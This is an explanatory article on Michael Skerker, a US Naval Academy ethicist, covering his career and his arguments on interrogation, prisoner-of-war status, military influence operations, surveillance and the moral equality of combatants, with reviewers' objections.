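# Michael Skerker, ethicist at the US Naval Academy: career, books and work on autonomous weapons

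## Who is Michael Skerker, and what does he do at the Naval Academy?

Michael Skerker is a professor in the Department of Leadership, Ethics, and Law at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, the college that educates future officers of the US Navy and Marine Corps. He writes on police, military and intelligence ethics. His two books are *An Ethics of Interrogation* (2010) and *The Moral Status of Combatants* (2020), a defence of the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to fight. He also wrote a 2020 paper with the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Much of this work is about how a detective, a spy or a soldier may do things to people that would wrong them if a private person did the same.

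### Education and posts

Skerker came to military ethics from religious studies. He earned a BA in comparative literature at Brown University in 1997, then a master's degree (1999) and a doctorate (2004) in ethics at the University of Chicago Divinity School, according to *Skerker, Michael*, an entry in RelBib, a bibliography of religious studies. His dissertation, "Pragmatism, Pluralism, and the Salience of Doubt", was about moral disagreement. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, starts from the fact that people may describe the same practice as good in one moral vocabulary and bad in another. Ethicists have often tried to find or design a neutral standard above both. Skerker argued that they should stop trying, and that they should not appeal to what all human beings or all moral systems have in common either. His later work takes a rather different approach,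 starting from rights that all people hold regardless of nationality.

The two articles he published in the year of his doctorate show his change of subject under way. In the *Journal of Religion* he criticised Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, the theory that a just society secures certain basic abilities for everyone. He thought it would leave less room for illiberal religions than Nussbaum wanted. In the *Journal of Military Ethics* he wrote about the use of human shields, in which a weaker force places its own civilians in the path of a stronger and more scrupulous one, which then cannot advance without breaking the rules of war. He published articles on non-coercive interrogation and on the rights of detained insurgents and terrorists in 2007, and an overview of Christian thinking about just war in 2008.

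None of the biographical notices names an employer for the years between Chicago and Annapolis, or gives the year he joined the Academy. He was probably there by the early 2010s, because the department's list in the US Naval Academy's *Faculty Publications* includes his work from 2010 to 2012. RelBib recorded him as an assistant professor, based on the Academy's website on 13 March 2019. The author note to his 2020 book, on Abbey's page for *The Moral Status of Combatants*, describes him as an associate professor. If the website was up to date, he was promoted to that rank in 2019 or 2020, but faculty pages often lag. The Academy now lists him as a full professor, though no source dates that promotion.

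### Teaching and training

The department teaches the subjects in its name, and its staff includes civilians and serving officers. The US Naval Academy's *Michael Good* page describes him as a military professor of ethics with a doctorate in philosophy who studies how people develop morally. Its *LT Nicholas Monck, JAGC, USN* page lists him as a Navy lawyer who teaches military law. Other members have published on mentoring, sexual assault at the service academies, and whether trust in leaders affects the reporting of unethical conduct.

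Skerker's entry lists him as "NE203 Professor", after the Academy's course in ethics and moral reasoning. The Academy's ethics teaching has ranged more widely than that course. The CV of the philosopher Shannon French (2021), a former colleague who taught there from 1997 to 2008, lists Moral Reasoning for Naval Leaders, Knowing Your Enemy, and a military ethics course on the code of the warrior, along with existentialism and Asian philosophy.

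The Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership produces the podcast Radio Stockdale for "aspiring Naval warriors". In a fourteen-minute episode from August 2020, *Interrogation and Torture*, Skerker (2020) discussed what torture is, which methods of questioning work, whether an irregular combatant differs from a criminal suspect, and how junior officers should expect to encounter these issues. The Center listed his academic interests as professional ethics, just war theory, moral pluralism, theological ethics and militant jihadism, so he was still interested in the subjects of his dissertation.

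He also works with people who already do these jobs. According to the biography on the US Naval Academy's *Michael B. Skerker, Ph.D* page, he has consulted with and written ethics training materials for four kinds of client:

- Naval Special Warfare, the part of the Navy that includes the SEALs
- the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a US government team for questioning terrorism suspects
- US law enforcement
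- Fortune 500 companies

The Academy mentions only Skerker's consulting for the interrogation group and the training materials. *Sorgu Etiği*, Adem Başpınar's Turkish review of the interrogation book, makes him a member of the group, which the Obama administration set up in 2009. The Academy is the better authority on its own professor, and no other source supports the claim that he was a member.

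Some of his research concerns the people who do such work and how it affects them. In *What Can Be Asked of Interrogators?*, Skerker (2020) starts from the observation that some interrogation techniques may do lasting moral and psychological harm to the interrogator. He rejects both the theory that professional life has a morality wholly separate from the ordinary kind and the theory that professionals must martyr themselves by using whatever method is expedient. Elsewhere he proposes that professional duties are basic moral principles as shaped by an institution, and he applies this to detectives who pose as fellow suspects in a holding cell. He writes that the method is highly effective but takes so much empathy with the suspect that the detective risks burning out. Philosophie.ch's *Michael Skerker* page also lists a 2017 chapter with Maria Hartwig and Timothy Luke on the ethics of current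 interrogation techniques.

In the author note to the 2020 book, Skerker states that the views are his alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the Academy, the Department of the Navy or any branch of the US government.

### Edited volumes and recent articles

Skerker's three co-edited collections include *Sovereignty and the New Executive Authority* and *Cyber Warfare Ethics* (2021). The first, edited with Claire Finkelstein for Oxford University Press, is about state sovereignty and the secret national security programmes that the United States began after the September 2001 attacks. (The Academy dates it to 2017, PhilPeople to 2018.) The second is about attacks that are covert, cheap and easy to deny. They are sometimes morally preferable to bombs, but they also tempt governments into hostile acts they would not have risked with conventional force.

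*Military Virtues* (2019), which Skerker edited with David Whetham and Don Carrick, is a book for serving officers that covers 14 virtues and has 38 contributors and 27 case studies. Skerker and the senior Marine in Iraq in 2003–4 wrote a case study about compassion for enemies, and Skerker also wrote one about the pressures that encourage dishonesty in the US Navy. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* series, admired the case studies but doubted the list of virtues. He objected that obedience, discipline and professionalism make an armed force effective, but a member of the SS could have all three. Aristotle thought of a virtue as part of living well as a human being, and these traits need not be part of that.

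In *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, Skerker (2023) examines military actions that use information to change how people behave, from leaflets urging surrender to forged documents. He argues that liberal states should presume it wrong to deceive or manipulate people who are not liable to such treatment, to use deception for an unjust end, or to carry out operations whose side effects are out of proportion to a just end.

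A person is "liable" to something, in the technical sense used here, if it does not wrong him. People normally have a right to honest dealing, and Skerker takes breaches of it seriously. A robbery victim at least knows he is being robbed, but the victim of a lie uses his own mind to serve the liar's interests while believing he is pursuing his own. An adult can forfeit the right to honest dealing by violating other people's rights or plotting to do so, or waive it by entering a permissible contest that involves trickery, as intelligence officers do.

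From this Skerker builds a test of four questions, which he wants to be simple enough for junior service members:

1. Is the content deceptive, or likely to stir up anti-social emotions such as hatred and fear?
2. Is the audience liable to deception or manipulation?
3. Is the purpose just?
4. Are the side effects proportionate to the purpose?

Senior officers should scrutinise the plan if the content is deceptive or inflammatory. The operation is presumptively immoral if the audience is not liable, the purpose is unjust or the side effects are disproportionate.

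Operation Mincemeat passes the test. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marine, gave it forged letters about an invasion of Greece, and let it wash up in Spain, where the authorities handed the letters to the Germans. The target was German military intelligence officers, who practised deception themselves, and the lie concerned troop movements that few civilians would have acted on. Operation Devastation fails because it targeted the general public and aimed to weaken a liberal state for the benefit of a totalitarian one. In 1968 East German secret police agents who had been working in West German research institutes "defected" to the East with a false story that West Germany was developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

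A CIA operation called LC-Cassock is a harder case for the test. In the 1960s the agency printed near-exact copies of East German magazines and added accurate news about the West and about the failings of East German officials. The readers had done nothing to make themselves liable to deception, so the operation should fail the test. Skerker is still inclined to allow it, because the CIA used a deception about authorship to undo an unjust deception about the world. He limits such exceptions to rare cases where one could justify the reasons for the deception to the people deceived. That limit is sensible, but it means the four questions do not settle the matter by themselves.

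Side effects are the harder problem, because planners know the blast radius of a bomb but not how long a lie will circulate. Skerker's example is *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which the tsarist secret police forged in 1903 and which jihadists and neo-Nazis still cite. He concludes that operators need considerable help from analysts and should stay out of unfamiliar situations without it. This is hard to reconcile with a test for junior personnel, since a lieutenant can tell whether a leaflet is false but can hardly forecast what it will do to a foreign society over twenty years. Skerker calls his conclusions tentative and leaves open whether a liberal state may ever do something immoral when all things are considered.

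He has applied similar reasoning to surveillance. In a 2016 chapter on cyberespionage, he argued that analyzing communications metadata (who contacted whom, and when) and running mass keyword searches can, in principle, respect the autonomy of people in liberal states, though storing metadata creates opportunities for abuse. His 2021 chapter on foreign intelligence targets rests on a contractualist theory, which grounds moral rules in terms that people could agree to. He asks which rights spies, soldiers, government employees and their families have given up, and therefore how a state may justly surveil each group.

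Two further pieces concern responsibility inside large organisations. In 2014 he wrote for people considering joining a large hierarchical organisation, such as a company or the military, where each member sees only part of what the organisation does. In a 2020 handbook chapter he argued that members of a group are sometimes responsible for more than they would be if they had made the same physical movements alone, and that this depends largely on how the group is organised. The Academy also lists recent articles on the ethics of customer selection and on proportionality in warfighting. Proportionality requires that an action's harm not be excessive for what it achieves.

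### Rights, and how people give them up

Skerker writes about war within just war theory, the body of moral thought on when a state may start a war and how soldiers may fight it. He relies heavily on the distinction between claim-rights and liberty-rights. A claim-right puts a duty on others, so if a woman has a claim-right not to be attacked, everyone else has a duty not to attack her. A liberty-right is only a permission. Someone who exercises it wrongs nobody, but other people need not help and may even try to stop him.

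Skerker uses poker as an example of permissible deception, and the game shows how claim-rights and liberty-rights work together. Suppose Anna plays poker with Ben. In ordinary life she has a claim-right that he not deceive her. By joining the game she cedes part of that right to the other players, which gives Ben a liberty-right to bluff about his cards. He does not gain a claim-right to succeed, so Anna may see through the bluff and take his money.

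Anna cedes her right not to be deceived only to the other players, and only within the game. A waiter who whispers a lie to her about Ben's hand still wrongs her, and so does Ben if he lies about what the chips are worth. Both may bluff because each cedes the same right to the other, regardless of which of them is the better person or has the better use for the winnings. Ceding a right also differs from forfeiting it. A card cheat forfeits rights by doing wrong, but Ben may deceive Anna even though she has done nothing wrong.

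## When does he think the state may interrogate someone?

In *An Ethics of Interrogation* (2010), Skerker argues roughly that the state may question people it has reason to suspect and people it captures in war. The methods it may use depend on whether the person has a right to keep his secret, and on how sure the state can be that he has lost that right. Five chapters deal with police work and three with war. According to the book's publisher, most earlier work on the ethics of interrogation was about torture. Skerker also covers the ordinary questioning of suspects and prisoners.

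### Police and suspects

Skerker starts from the idea that people are moral equals. As the psychologist David Neequaye (2023) summarises the argument in *A Theory of Ethics to Guide Investigative Interviewing Research*, people may exercise their rights as long as they do not impede anyone else's. Someone who impedes another person's rights can no longer expect others to respect his in full. Others may restrain him, but only as much as is needed to restore equality.

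Skerker determines the limits of a right by asking whether everyone could exercise it in the same way at once. In his chapter for Miller, Henschke and Feltes (2021), *Counter-Terrorism*, which restates much of the book, he imagines a man swinging a golf club in a crowded train carriage. The man could not rationally agree to all the other passengers swinging clubs too, because he would have no room to swing his own. He therefore temporarily forfeits his claim to the club, and another passenger may take it from him.

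Police powers rest on a similar argument about what people could agree to. Skerker (2011), in *The Rights of Irregular Combatants*, an article that draws on the book, counts state coercion as legitimate when it is necessary to secure the conditions for people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Nobody who enjoys his rights could rationally reject such coercion, because he would be rejecting the institutions that protect his freedom in the name of freedom. The contract is hypothetical, so it does not matter whether anyone ever signed it. It does matter that the authorities enforce rights-protecting laws effectively and fairly, so the argument does nothing for a police force that fails to. (PhilPeople dates this article to 2007, but it appeared in spring 2011 and cites the book.)

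People also have a right to keep their thoughts private, since knowing someone's memories, opinions and past actions can give others power over him. The right to silence is this right applied to questioning. But Skerker argues that because privacy matters for protecting autonomy, it cannot cover plots against other people's autonomy. Everyone can keep personal secrets at the same time, but if everyone plotted against others, that would fail the golf-club test. A burglar, for example, has forfeited the right to keep his burglary secret.

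A guilty suspect may still keep silent, because the detective cannot tell who has forfeited the right to silence. Any suspect may be innocent, and state agents make mistakes. To protect the innocent, the state must leave the right in place for everyone it merely suspects, and may not punish them for refusing to answer.

Questioning him does not wrong him either. The right to silence is a claim-right against being forced to answer, and asking a question doesn't by itself force anyone to answer. Detention does restrict his freedom, however, and questions intrude on his privacy. Skerker's 2017 chapter with the psychologists Maria Hartwig and Timothy Luke deals with this by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. As Neequaye reports it, a warranted and temporary restriction, such as holding a murder suspect to ask where he was, infringes his rights without violating them.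 But police hold an interview partly to find out whether they had good reason to hold it, so they always risk doing more to an innocent person than the facts would have justified.

The law also grants a privilege against compelled self-incrimination, so nobody has to supply evidence against himself. Skerker thinks this serves the public as well as the suspect. Police who cannot beat a confession out of someone have to gather evidence, and a lawyer makes it harder for them to invent evidence or extract a false confession. This protects the public because imprisoning an innocent person benefits only the real offender.

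The 2017 chapter sorts interview methods by whether the interviewer wants a confession or information. Interviewers who seek a confession presume guilt and use pressure and deception, such as playing down or exaggerating the consequences of the crime. These methods reliably produce some false confessions, and Hartwig, Luke and Skerker argue that they also damage the integrity of the interviewers and their institutions. The three prefer information-gathering methods such as PEACE, in which the interviewer prepares, explains the process, lets the suspect give a full account, and evaluates the interview afterwards. Neequaye proposes that psychologists should recommend methods that leave people free to decide what they disclose, and state the limits of any method that does not. This standard would also count against a few information-gathering methods that work by getting people to reveal things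 without noticing.

### Why a prisoner of war is not a criminal

Captors may not try a captured soldier for killing people or burning buildings unless he committed war crimes. Skerker looks for the moral basis of this immunity and first considers honour. On the chivalric view, soldiers in uniform accept danger and draw fire away from civilians, so their captors owe them respect. Skerker finds this argument weak. A conscript may be a coward whose officers marched him to the front at gunpoint, and even a volunteer wears his uniform because his superiors make him. It would also be odd for a state to honour enemy troops for bravery in killing its own.

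Self-interest is a better reason, since each side treats its prisoners well in the hope that the other will too. It even explains why a government might offer good treatment to guerrillas who have nowhere to hold prisoners, because the offer gives them a reason to identify themselves and to spare soldiers who surrender. But it does not explain why prisoners should live as well as the captor's own troops or escape prosecution. A rich country could probably win over hungry fighters with three meals a day and still put them on trial.

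Skerker settles on a political justification. He argues that a soldier kills on orders, as an agent of his state, not for money or revenge. The state that captures him has authorised its own soldiers to do the same, so he is no better or worse than they are. His captors hold him to keep him off the battlefield, not to punish him. The argument doesn't depend on the soldier's cause being good, and Skerker points out that soldiers who fought for the Nazi regime had prisoner-of-war status.

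### Which irregular fighters qualify

Insurgents and militia members are harder to classify because they may not serve a state. Under the Third Geneva Convention they must obey a responsible commander, wear a uniform or emblem, carry their arms openly and follow the laws of war. A 1977 protocol relaxes the rule about uniforms, which Skerker thinks is a mistake. He compares the uniform to a health inspector's badge. Chefs may throw out a stranger who rifles through their pantry but not an inspector, and they need the badge to tell the difference.

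Since the political justification is the one that works, Skerker asks how closely an irregular force resembles the army of a functioning government. In the 2011 article, a fighter should receive prisoner-of-war status if he meets all of these conditions:

- He serves an organisation that controls territory and provides basic government services there while respecting people's rights.
- The setting is foreign occupation, colonial rule, the collapse of a state, or systematically unjust rule by a native government.
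- He wears an identifying emblem and carries his arms openly.
- He otherwise obeys the laws and customs of war.

Al-Qaeda fails, as do lone attackers such as Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. So does the Hutaree, a Michigan militia whose members the authorities arrested for plotting war on the US government.

Başpınar reports that the book grants the status whether or not the fighters' ideology is right. That is true of what they want to build, but under the second condition the status does depend on whom they are fighting. Başpınar also writes that Skerker would include fighters who do not meet the standard criteria, such as wearing a uniform. The 2011 article requires fighters to wear emblems and carry arms openly, so either Skerker tightened his test within a year or Başpınar read it loosely.

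The requirement to control territory is strict. A resistance movement that governs nothing in an occupied city would seem to fail it, even though a dictator's conscript qualifies automatically. Skerker's chapter for Miller and colleagues requires only tangible connections to an existing or emerging political entity.

He has since retracted a point about spies from the book's sixth chapter. He argues that agents who kill or commit sabotage in civilian clothes should face ordinary criminal trials, because the prospect of trial discourages states from sending them and so protects civilians who might be mistaken for them. He thinks spies who only collect information have a moral claim to something like prisoner-of-war status, but he sees no practical use for it because peacetime espionage has no end of hostilities when they could be released.

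### Talk, threats and torture

In "Intelligence ethics and non-coercive interrogation" (2007), Skerker took his definition of noncoercive interrogation from US Army and CIA manuals. Such interrogation avoids physical pressure and relies on talk, including deceit and emotional manipulation. He writes in the abstract on PhilPeople that viewers of television police dramas would recognise most of it. His later work differs by treating threats and blackmail as coercion even when nobody touches the prisoner.

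Skerker permits noncoercive methods against all detainees, within limits. Interrogators may trick a prisoner of war, play on his emotions or offer him rewards, and the prisoner may stay silent or lie in return. A criminal suspect has more protection, because he may be an innocent person with a right to honest and respectful treatment. Interrogators may limit these rights only as far as everyone could accept for the sake of finding the guilty. Skerker, who was involved for almost a decade with an advisory committee to the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group's research unit, now adds that interrogators should choose, from the most effective methods, the one that best respects the rights of everyone concerned. He considers methods based on rapport both more effective and more ethical than trickery or emotional pressure.

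His conclusions about coercion depend on who is being questioned. He thinks threats and blackmail wrong a suspect who may be innocent, and also a prisoner of war, who is entitled to his military secrets much as a company is entitled to its trade secrets. They do not wrong a fighter whom the captors have positively identified and who fails the tests for prisoner-of-war status, because he had no right to make his attacks and so has no right to conceal them. Skerker still advises against using threats and blackmail on such a fighter, because a threat loses its force whether or not the interrogator carries it out, and blackmail risks scandal.

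He rejects torture for every kind of detainee. Violence may be justified when nothing else will stop a physical attack, but a prisoner under guard is not attacking anyone. Shooting a soldier directly incapacitates him, but inflicting pain does not directly produce the truth. The victim will usually say anything to make the pain stop, and the torturer cannot tell which statements are true. In the 2021 chapter, however, Skerker writes that "proportionate levels of force" would in principle be permissible against an identified fighter without prisoner-of-war status. He presumably means something short of torture, but even that is hard to reconcile with his earlier rule that violence is only for stopping an attack.

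There is still disagreement about where coercion begins. *Coercion, Interrogation, and Prisoners of War* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2022) argues that the law of war uses too broad a concept of coercion, since any way of extracting information is coercive in some sense. It proposes a moralised definition, in which whether something counts as coercion depends partly on whether it is wrong. Skerker's poker analogy is somewhat similar, because the rules of the game determine which pressure is fair. The drawback of the moralised definition is that one must already know which methods are wrong before it helps.

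### One question and three detainees

Suppose an interrogator asks three men where their partners are and what they plan to do next.

Skerker thinks a detective must tell a burglary suspect, before questioning him, that he may remain silent and have a lawyer. If the suspect is guilty, he has no moral right to keep his crime secret, but the detective does not know whether he is guilty, and may not threaten him or penalise his silence.

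The uniformed prisoner gets no such warning and no lawyer, although he has done nothing wrong. He does not need these protections because nothing he reveals about ordinary combat can convict him. The interrogator may pretend to know the answer already, but may not punish him for withholding it.

How captors may treat the insurgent depends heavily on what they know. If his group passes Skerker's tests, they must treat him like the soldier. If it fails and they caught him during an attack, they would not wrong him by threatening him with prison or deportation. Often, though, they are holding a man in civilian clothes who insists that he is innocent, perhaps contradicted by an unreliable informant. That man is in the same position as the burglary suspect.

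The state must also choose between prosecuting an insurgent who fails the tests and questioning him as it would a soldier. If it prosecutes him, it must give him the right to silence and a lawyer. If it questions him as a soldier, it must give up the prosecution and hold him humanely until hostilities end, which may be for the rest of his life. Skerker calls this an "unhappy compromise" and prefers trials wherever they are possible, partly because a trial is more likely to free an innocent man. He sees no need for a third legal system designed for terrorists.

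### The reviews

The philosopher J. Jeremy Wisnewski, who had already criticized arguments for torture, reviewed the book in the journal *Ethics* in 2011. In a 2008 article, he examined the "ticking bomb" case, in which only torture can stop a bomb from killing millions. He argued that the case seems persuasive only because people leave the word "torture" vague and treat the facts about torture as irrelevant. Skerker's case against torture relies heavily on such facts.

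One of Başpınar's two objections is that Skerker puts the liberal democratic state beyond challenge as long as it meets its citizens' basic needs, because any revolt against it then becomes a crime. This overstates Skerker's position in the 2011 article. He says a government must also respect rights and enforce its laws fairly, and he explicitly allows for armed resistance to systematic injustice. He also doesn't reserve legitimacy for liberal democracies, since a tribal council or even a warlord could qualify by protecting people's rights. But the objection is partly right, because the government holding the rebels will usually decide whether it is itself "basically just", and a mistreated minority in an otherwise decent state would find it hard to meet Skerker's conditions.

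Başpınar also complains that the book idealises the soldier as a patriotic citizen whom the state has more or less compelled to fight, in a war between balanced powers, in a uniform that stands for chivalry and courage. He objects that modern American wars depend on paid professionals and private contractors. His point about chivalry does not apply to at least the 2011 article, where Skerker dismisses the argument from honour as an anachronism. Skerker also limits respect for military service to soldiers of "at least a basically just state", so patriotism is not enough to earn it.

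The objection about compulsion is stronger. Skerker's political justification treats the soldier's reason and will as "in a sense, inert", so that morally the state does the killing. He can reply that a volunteer also acts on orders and that a salary does not make the volunteer a murderer. Yet a professional who freely chose the job is hardly inert, and Skerker does not explain in the 2011 article why that choice should make no difference.

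## Why does he think soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight?

Skerker's account of prisoners of war relied on the idea that a soldier does no wrong merely by fighting, whatever cause he fights for. He defends that idea at length in *The Moral Status of Combatants* (2020). Roughly, he argues that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and that because of this duty, enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war do not wrong each other.

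### Walzer and McMahan

Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern defence of the moral equality of combatants in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). As Christian Barry and Lars Christie explain in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Walzer starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be attacked. In Walzer's view, a soldier loses this right by letting his state make him dangerous, even if he had few other options. In exchange, he gains the right to kill enemy soldiers, who have lost and gained the same rights. Whether to go to war is "the king's business", so the soldier is responsible only for how he fights.

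In the opening chapter of *The Moral Status of Combatants*, Skerker explains that soldiers on both sides are equal only in what they may do and what others may do to them. One soldier may still be braver or more honest than another, and one side may have the better cause, just as one of two opposing lawyers may have the guilty client. Soldiers' permission to kill goes well beyond ordinary self-defence, because they may kill an enemy who is retreating or far from the front, as long as the enemy has not surrendered and is not incapacitated. Skerker calls this equality the Western consensus of the last three to four centuries. Gregory Reichberg argues in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* (2013) that the traditional just war theorists never expressly developed the doctrine.

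The most influential critic is Jeff McMahan, who set out the revisionist case in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006). A person who fights off an unjust attacker keeps the right not to be attacked, as does a police officer who opens fire to stop a murderer. If the murderer kills the officer, he is responsible for one more wrongful death. McMahan thinks soldiers who resist an unjust invasion are in the officer's position. They endanger the invaders, but they have done nothing to lose their rights. Invaders who obey every rule of war are therefore still killing innocent people for an unjust end.

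If McMahan is right, soldiers on the unjust side cannot even follow the rules of war properly. Skerker illustrates his opponents' argument with a conscientious German officer in Poland in 1939. The officer attacks only military targets, and only when the advantage to Germany is proportionate to the harm to Polish civilians. A revisionist would say the officer's calculation fails because progress towards an unjust conquest is not a good and so cannot outweigh any harm.

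McMahan also answers the usual defences of an equal right to fight. He argues that people whose country has been invaded have not agreed to let the invaders kill them. Even if they had, an unjust war has other victims, such as the civilians who lose their political independence. Soldiers often don't know whether their cause is just, but someone who is about to kill strangers needs good grounds for thinking it is permissible. Wars in which neither side has a just cause are probably more common than wars in which both do, so most soldiers in history have fought without one. In *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* (2007), McMahan concludes that a soldier's uncertainty favours refusing to fight.

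Skerker admits it may sound odd to say that "grandpa" had no more right to fight the Nazis than they had to fight him. But he thinks putting revisionism into law would be dangerous. Soldiers could refuse to deploy, victors could prosecute everyone who had fought on the unjust side, and civilians who had supported the war might become targets. Barry and Christie report that revisionists also see good reasons to keep the law equal for both sides, and that they reject only the moral doctrine.

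### From shared rights to a right to fight

Skerker first attacks the comparison with muggers and murderers, arguing that revisionists assume without justification that killing in war is like killing in self-defence on a larger scale. According to Seumas Miller's 2021 review of the book in *Philosophy in Review*, Skerker argues instead that an organisation can act unjustly through the justified actions of its members, just as a vote can produce an outcome that nobody voted for. On this view, the injustice of a war does not "scale down" to each soldier's part in it, so a soldier's contribution is necessarily unjustified only if he is culpable for it.

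This removes an obstacle, but it does not yet give anyone a right to fight. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a 2020 paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, contains a short version of Skerker's argument for that right. The argument starts from joint rights, such as collective security and political self-determination, which people can enjoy only as members of a group. Because nobody can secure these rights alone, people share a responsibility to secure them for each other, and they meet it partly by creating institutions such as governments, police forces and armies. The professionals in these institutions take over most of the responsibility, so a police officer who follows proper procedures is fulfilling a moral duty as well as doing a job. Skerker takes this account of institutions from Miller.

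Everyone else has a duty to support the institutions by paying taxes, obeying the rules and not undermining the institutions, as long as these are just and protect people's rights most effectively. People must also cede certain claim-rights to the professionals. For example, a suspect owes it to his neighbours to let competent officers arrest him when they have evidence and follow due process.

Skerker then extends the duty to foreign institutions. People must support just institutions because they have a more basic duty to help protect other people's rights, whatever their nationality. This is why a tourist must obey the local police. She owes foreign institutions little else in peacetime, but the duty requires much more in war. The enemy's army also protects people, and its soldiers could not do this without wronging their opponents if those opponents kept a full right not to be attacked.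 Soldiers on each side therefore cede that right to soldiers on the other. Each gains only a liberty-right to attack, so the other may shoot back.

Skerker's boldest step is to extend the argument from tourists to soldiers, since the police protect the tourist while the enemy is trying to kill the soldier. He replies that soldiers benefit from the practice as a whole. The principle of necessity lets a soldier attack the people he must attack to take a hill, and it also protects him from gratuitous violence.

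Skerker uses a test he calls the security standard to work out what the rules should be. His 2021 chapter *The rights of foreign intelligence targets* describes it in three stages. Planners list the feasible tactics, keep those that work best without disproportionate harm, and then choose the ones that most respect people's rights. He thinks professionals, the people they protect and the people they target could all accept rules chosen this way.

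### Consent that nobody gives

Skerker says we can "model" soldiers as ceding their right not to be killed by foreign armies, given the duty they already have and the benefits they get from the rules, even though they never explicitly agree to this. In the 2021 chapter, he explains that professional norms rest on collective responsibilities and that hypothetical consent only settles the details of those norms. This partly answers the objection that soldiers can't be bound by an agreement they never made.

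He also denies that soldiers waive their right to life, because a general waiver would let anyone kill them. But in the 2021 chapter he writes that recruits "arguably waive" their claim-rights against attack when they enlist, and cites the last chapter of the book. The two statements are compatible if the waiver applies only to enemy soldiers. But then the recruit's choice to enlist matters much more than the duty to support just institutions, and Skerker is not consistent about which of them justifies the equal right to fight.

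Skerker argues that soldiers cede their rights only to the forces of "basically just" states. He defines these roughly as he did in his work on interrogation, as states that largely respect basic rights and enforce the law fairly, but need not be democracies. In the 2021 chapter he uses John Rawls's term "decent states" for what seems to be much the same group, and he allows Russia, China and Iran to conduct foreign intelligence to defend their people. He excludes states whose governments largely neglect ordinary people and rule for the benefit of a clique, and states so repressive that their people would rationally prefer a foreign invasion.

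Skerker argues that even if soldiers agreed that only the just side may fight, nobody could apply the rule. No international body can definitively rule on which side is just and enforce its ruling, so political leaders have to rely on their own judgement. Before a war starts, there is also no basis for letting one country's soldiers protect their state while forbidding another's to do the same.

### Two soldiers in an unjust invasion

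Suppose Northland, a basically just state, invades Southland to seize a province with a lot of coal. Northland has no good claim to the province. Erik volunteered for Northland's army two years ago, and Marta volunteered for Southland's.

On Skerker's theory, Erik should deploy when ordered. He may shoot at Marta in battle or shell the barracks where she is sleeping. She may do the same to him, and neither wrongs the other. Erik would wrong her if he killed her after she surrendered or used a weapon that caused needless suffering, because she did not cede her rights against those things. A Northland civilian who crossed the border and shot her would also wrong her, since she ceded her right only to enemy combatants.

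McMahan would judge the same events differently. In his view, Marta may kill Erik if that is necessary to stop the invasion, but Erik may not shoot back, even to save his own life. If Erik kills her, he wrongs both her and the people whose province he is helping to take.

Skerker can say that Northland's leaders wrong Marta, because the traditional view he defends places almost all the blame for an unjust war on leaders. Similarly, a corrupt court wrongs an innocent defendant, but the jailer who locks him up may not. McMahan accepts something like this for jailers, but doubts that it covers an executioner who knows the prisoner is innocent and could help him escape. Erik's job is closer to the executioner's than to the jailer's.

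### Conscripts, civilians and soldiers of unjust states

The 2020 paper covers only volunteers. It says that conscripts need a more complex argument, but doesn't give one. Skerker could base that argument partly on the duty to support just institutions, which falls on everyone, whether or not they enlisted. But he also relies on the fact that volunteers accept the role of a soldier and its norms, and conscripts may not have accepted either. This is a serious gap if Southland responds to the invasion by drafting its young people, because it is least clear that those soldiers have agreed to let Erik shoot them.

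Civilians keep their right not to be deliberately attacked. Skerker thinks they give up some protection against being killed as a side effect, because they want their own army to defend them and an army can rarely do that without endangering foreign civilians. If Erik's unit shells a fuel depot and unavoidably kills a baker next door, he does not wrong the baker as long as the harm was proportionate.

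The baker's position depends on having an army on his side. In the 2021 chapter, Skerker imagines a bodyguard who can stop an attacker only by endangering a bystander. She has not agreed to this risk, but she would have if everyone, including her, employed bodyguards who fought the same way. Civilians under an unjust regime have no legitimate protectors and are more like hostages. Skerker concludes that foreign spies wrong these civilians by collecting their messages as a side effect of spying on someone else, though a "lesser evil" argument may justify it. If the same reasoning applies to bombs, civilians in the worst states have a stronger complaint against being killed as a side effect than civilians in decent ones do.

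Skerker writes in that chapter that soldiers who serve an unjust regime are "effectively serving criminal organizations", and Miller reports that in the book he denies moral equality to soldiers of gravely unjust states. Nazi Germany plainly did not respect its inhabitants' basic rights, so "grandpa" had a better right to fight than German soldiers did. This is a large concession, because Walzer's doctrine was supposed to hold for every war. McMahan had argued that no defence based on just institutions could cover every war, and Skerker seems to agree, defending a narrower equality. His earlier argument that German soldiers qualified as prisoners of war now needs some other basis, such as the captor's interest in reciprocity.

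### What the reviewers made of it

Miller's review is favourable overall. He says Skerker "succeeds admirably" in showing that most revisionists cannot account for the rights and duties of people who act within institutions. Skerker's argument draws on Miller's own theory of institutions, but Miller does not think it proves that soldiers are morally equal. In *War, Reciprocity and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Miller maintains that those who fight a just war differ morally from those who do not.

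One of Miller's criticisms is that Skerker's argument overlooks soldiers' share of responsibility for the war. People who vote in good faith usually commit themselves to the result, even if they voted against it, so they share responsibility for it. Miller agrees with Skerker that this responsibility may become very weak when many people take part and each is far from the outcome. But that would reduce the responsibility of a clerk in Northland's pay office more than it would reduce Erik's.

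Skerker also argues in the book that soldiers must obey even when a war is manifestly unjust. He reasons that armies cannot practically let soldiers choose their wars and that there is no effective world government, so only a norm of obedience without exceptions can protect any political community over time. He compares the soldier to a judge who excludes inadmissible evidence and acquits a guilty defendant. The judge reaches the wrong result but acts correctly, because the procedure is worth following.

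Miller objects that a decision to go to war is much less reliable than a court's verdict. Judges apply fairly precise laws to established facts, while political leaders guess at the future in pursuit of vague goals such as the national interest. He suggests that Skerker require the leaders to be democratically elected, so that the public would be more likely to support the war. I doubt this would help much. Voters can support an unjust war, and McMahan had already noted how easily American presidents got Congress to authorise the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. The requirement would also exclude the undemocratic states that Skerker deliberately includes.

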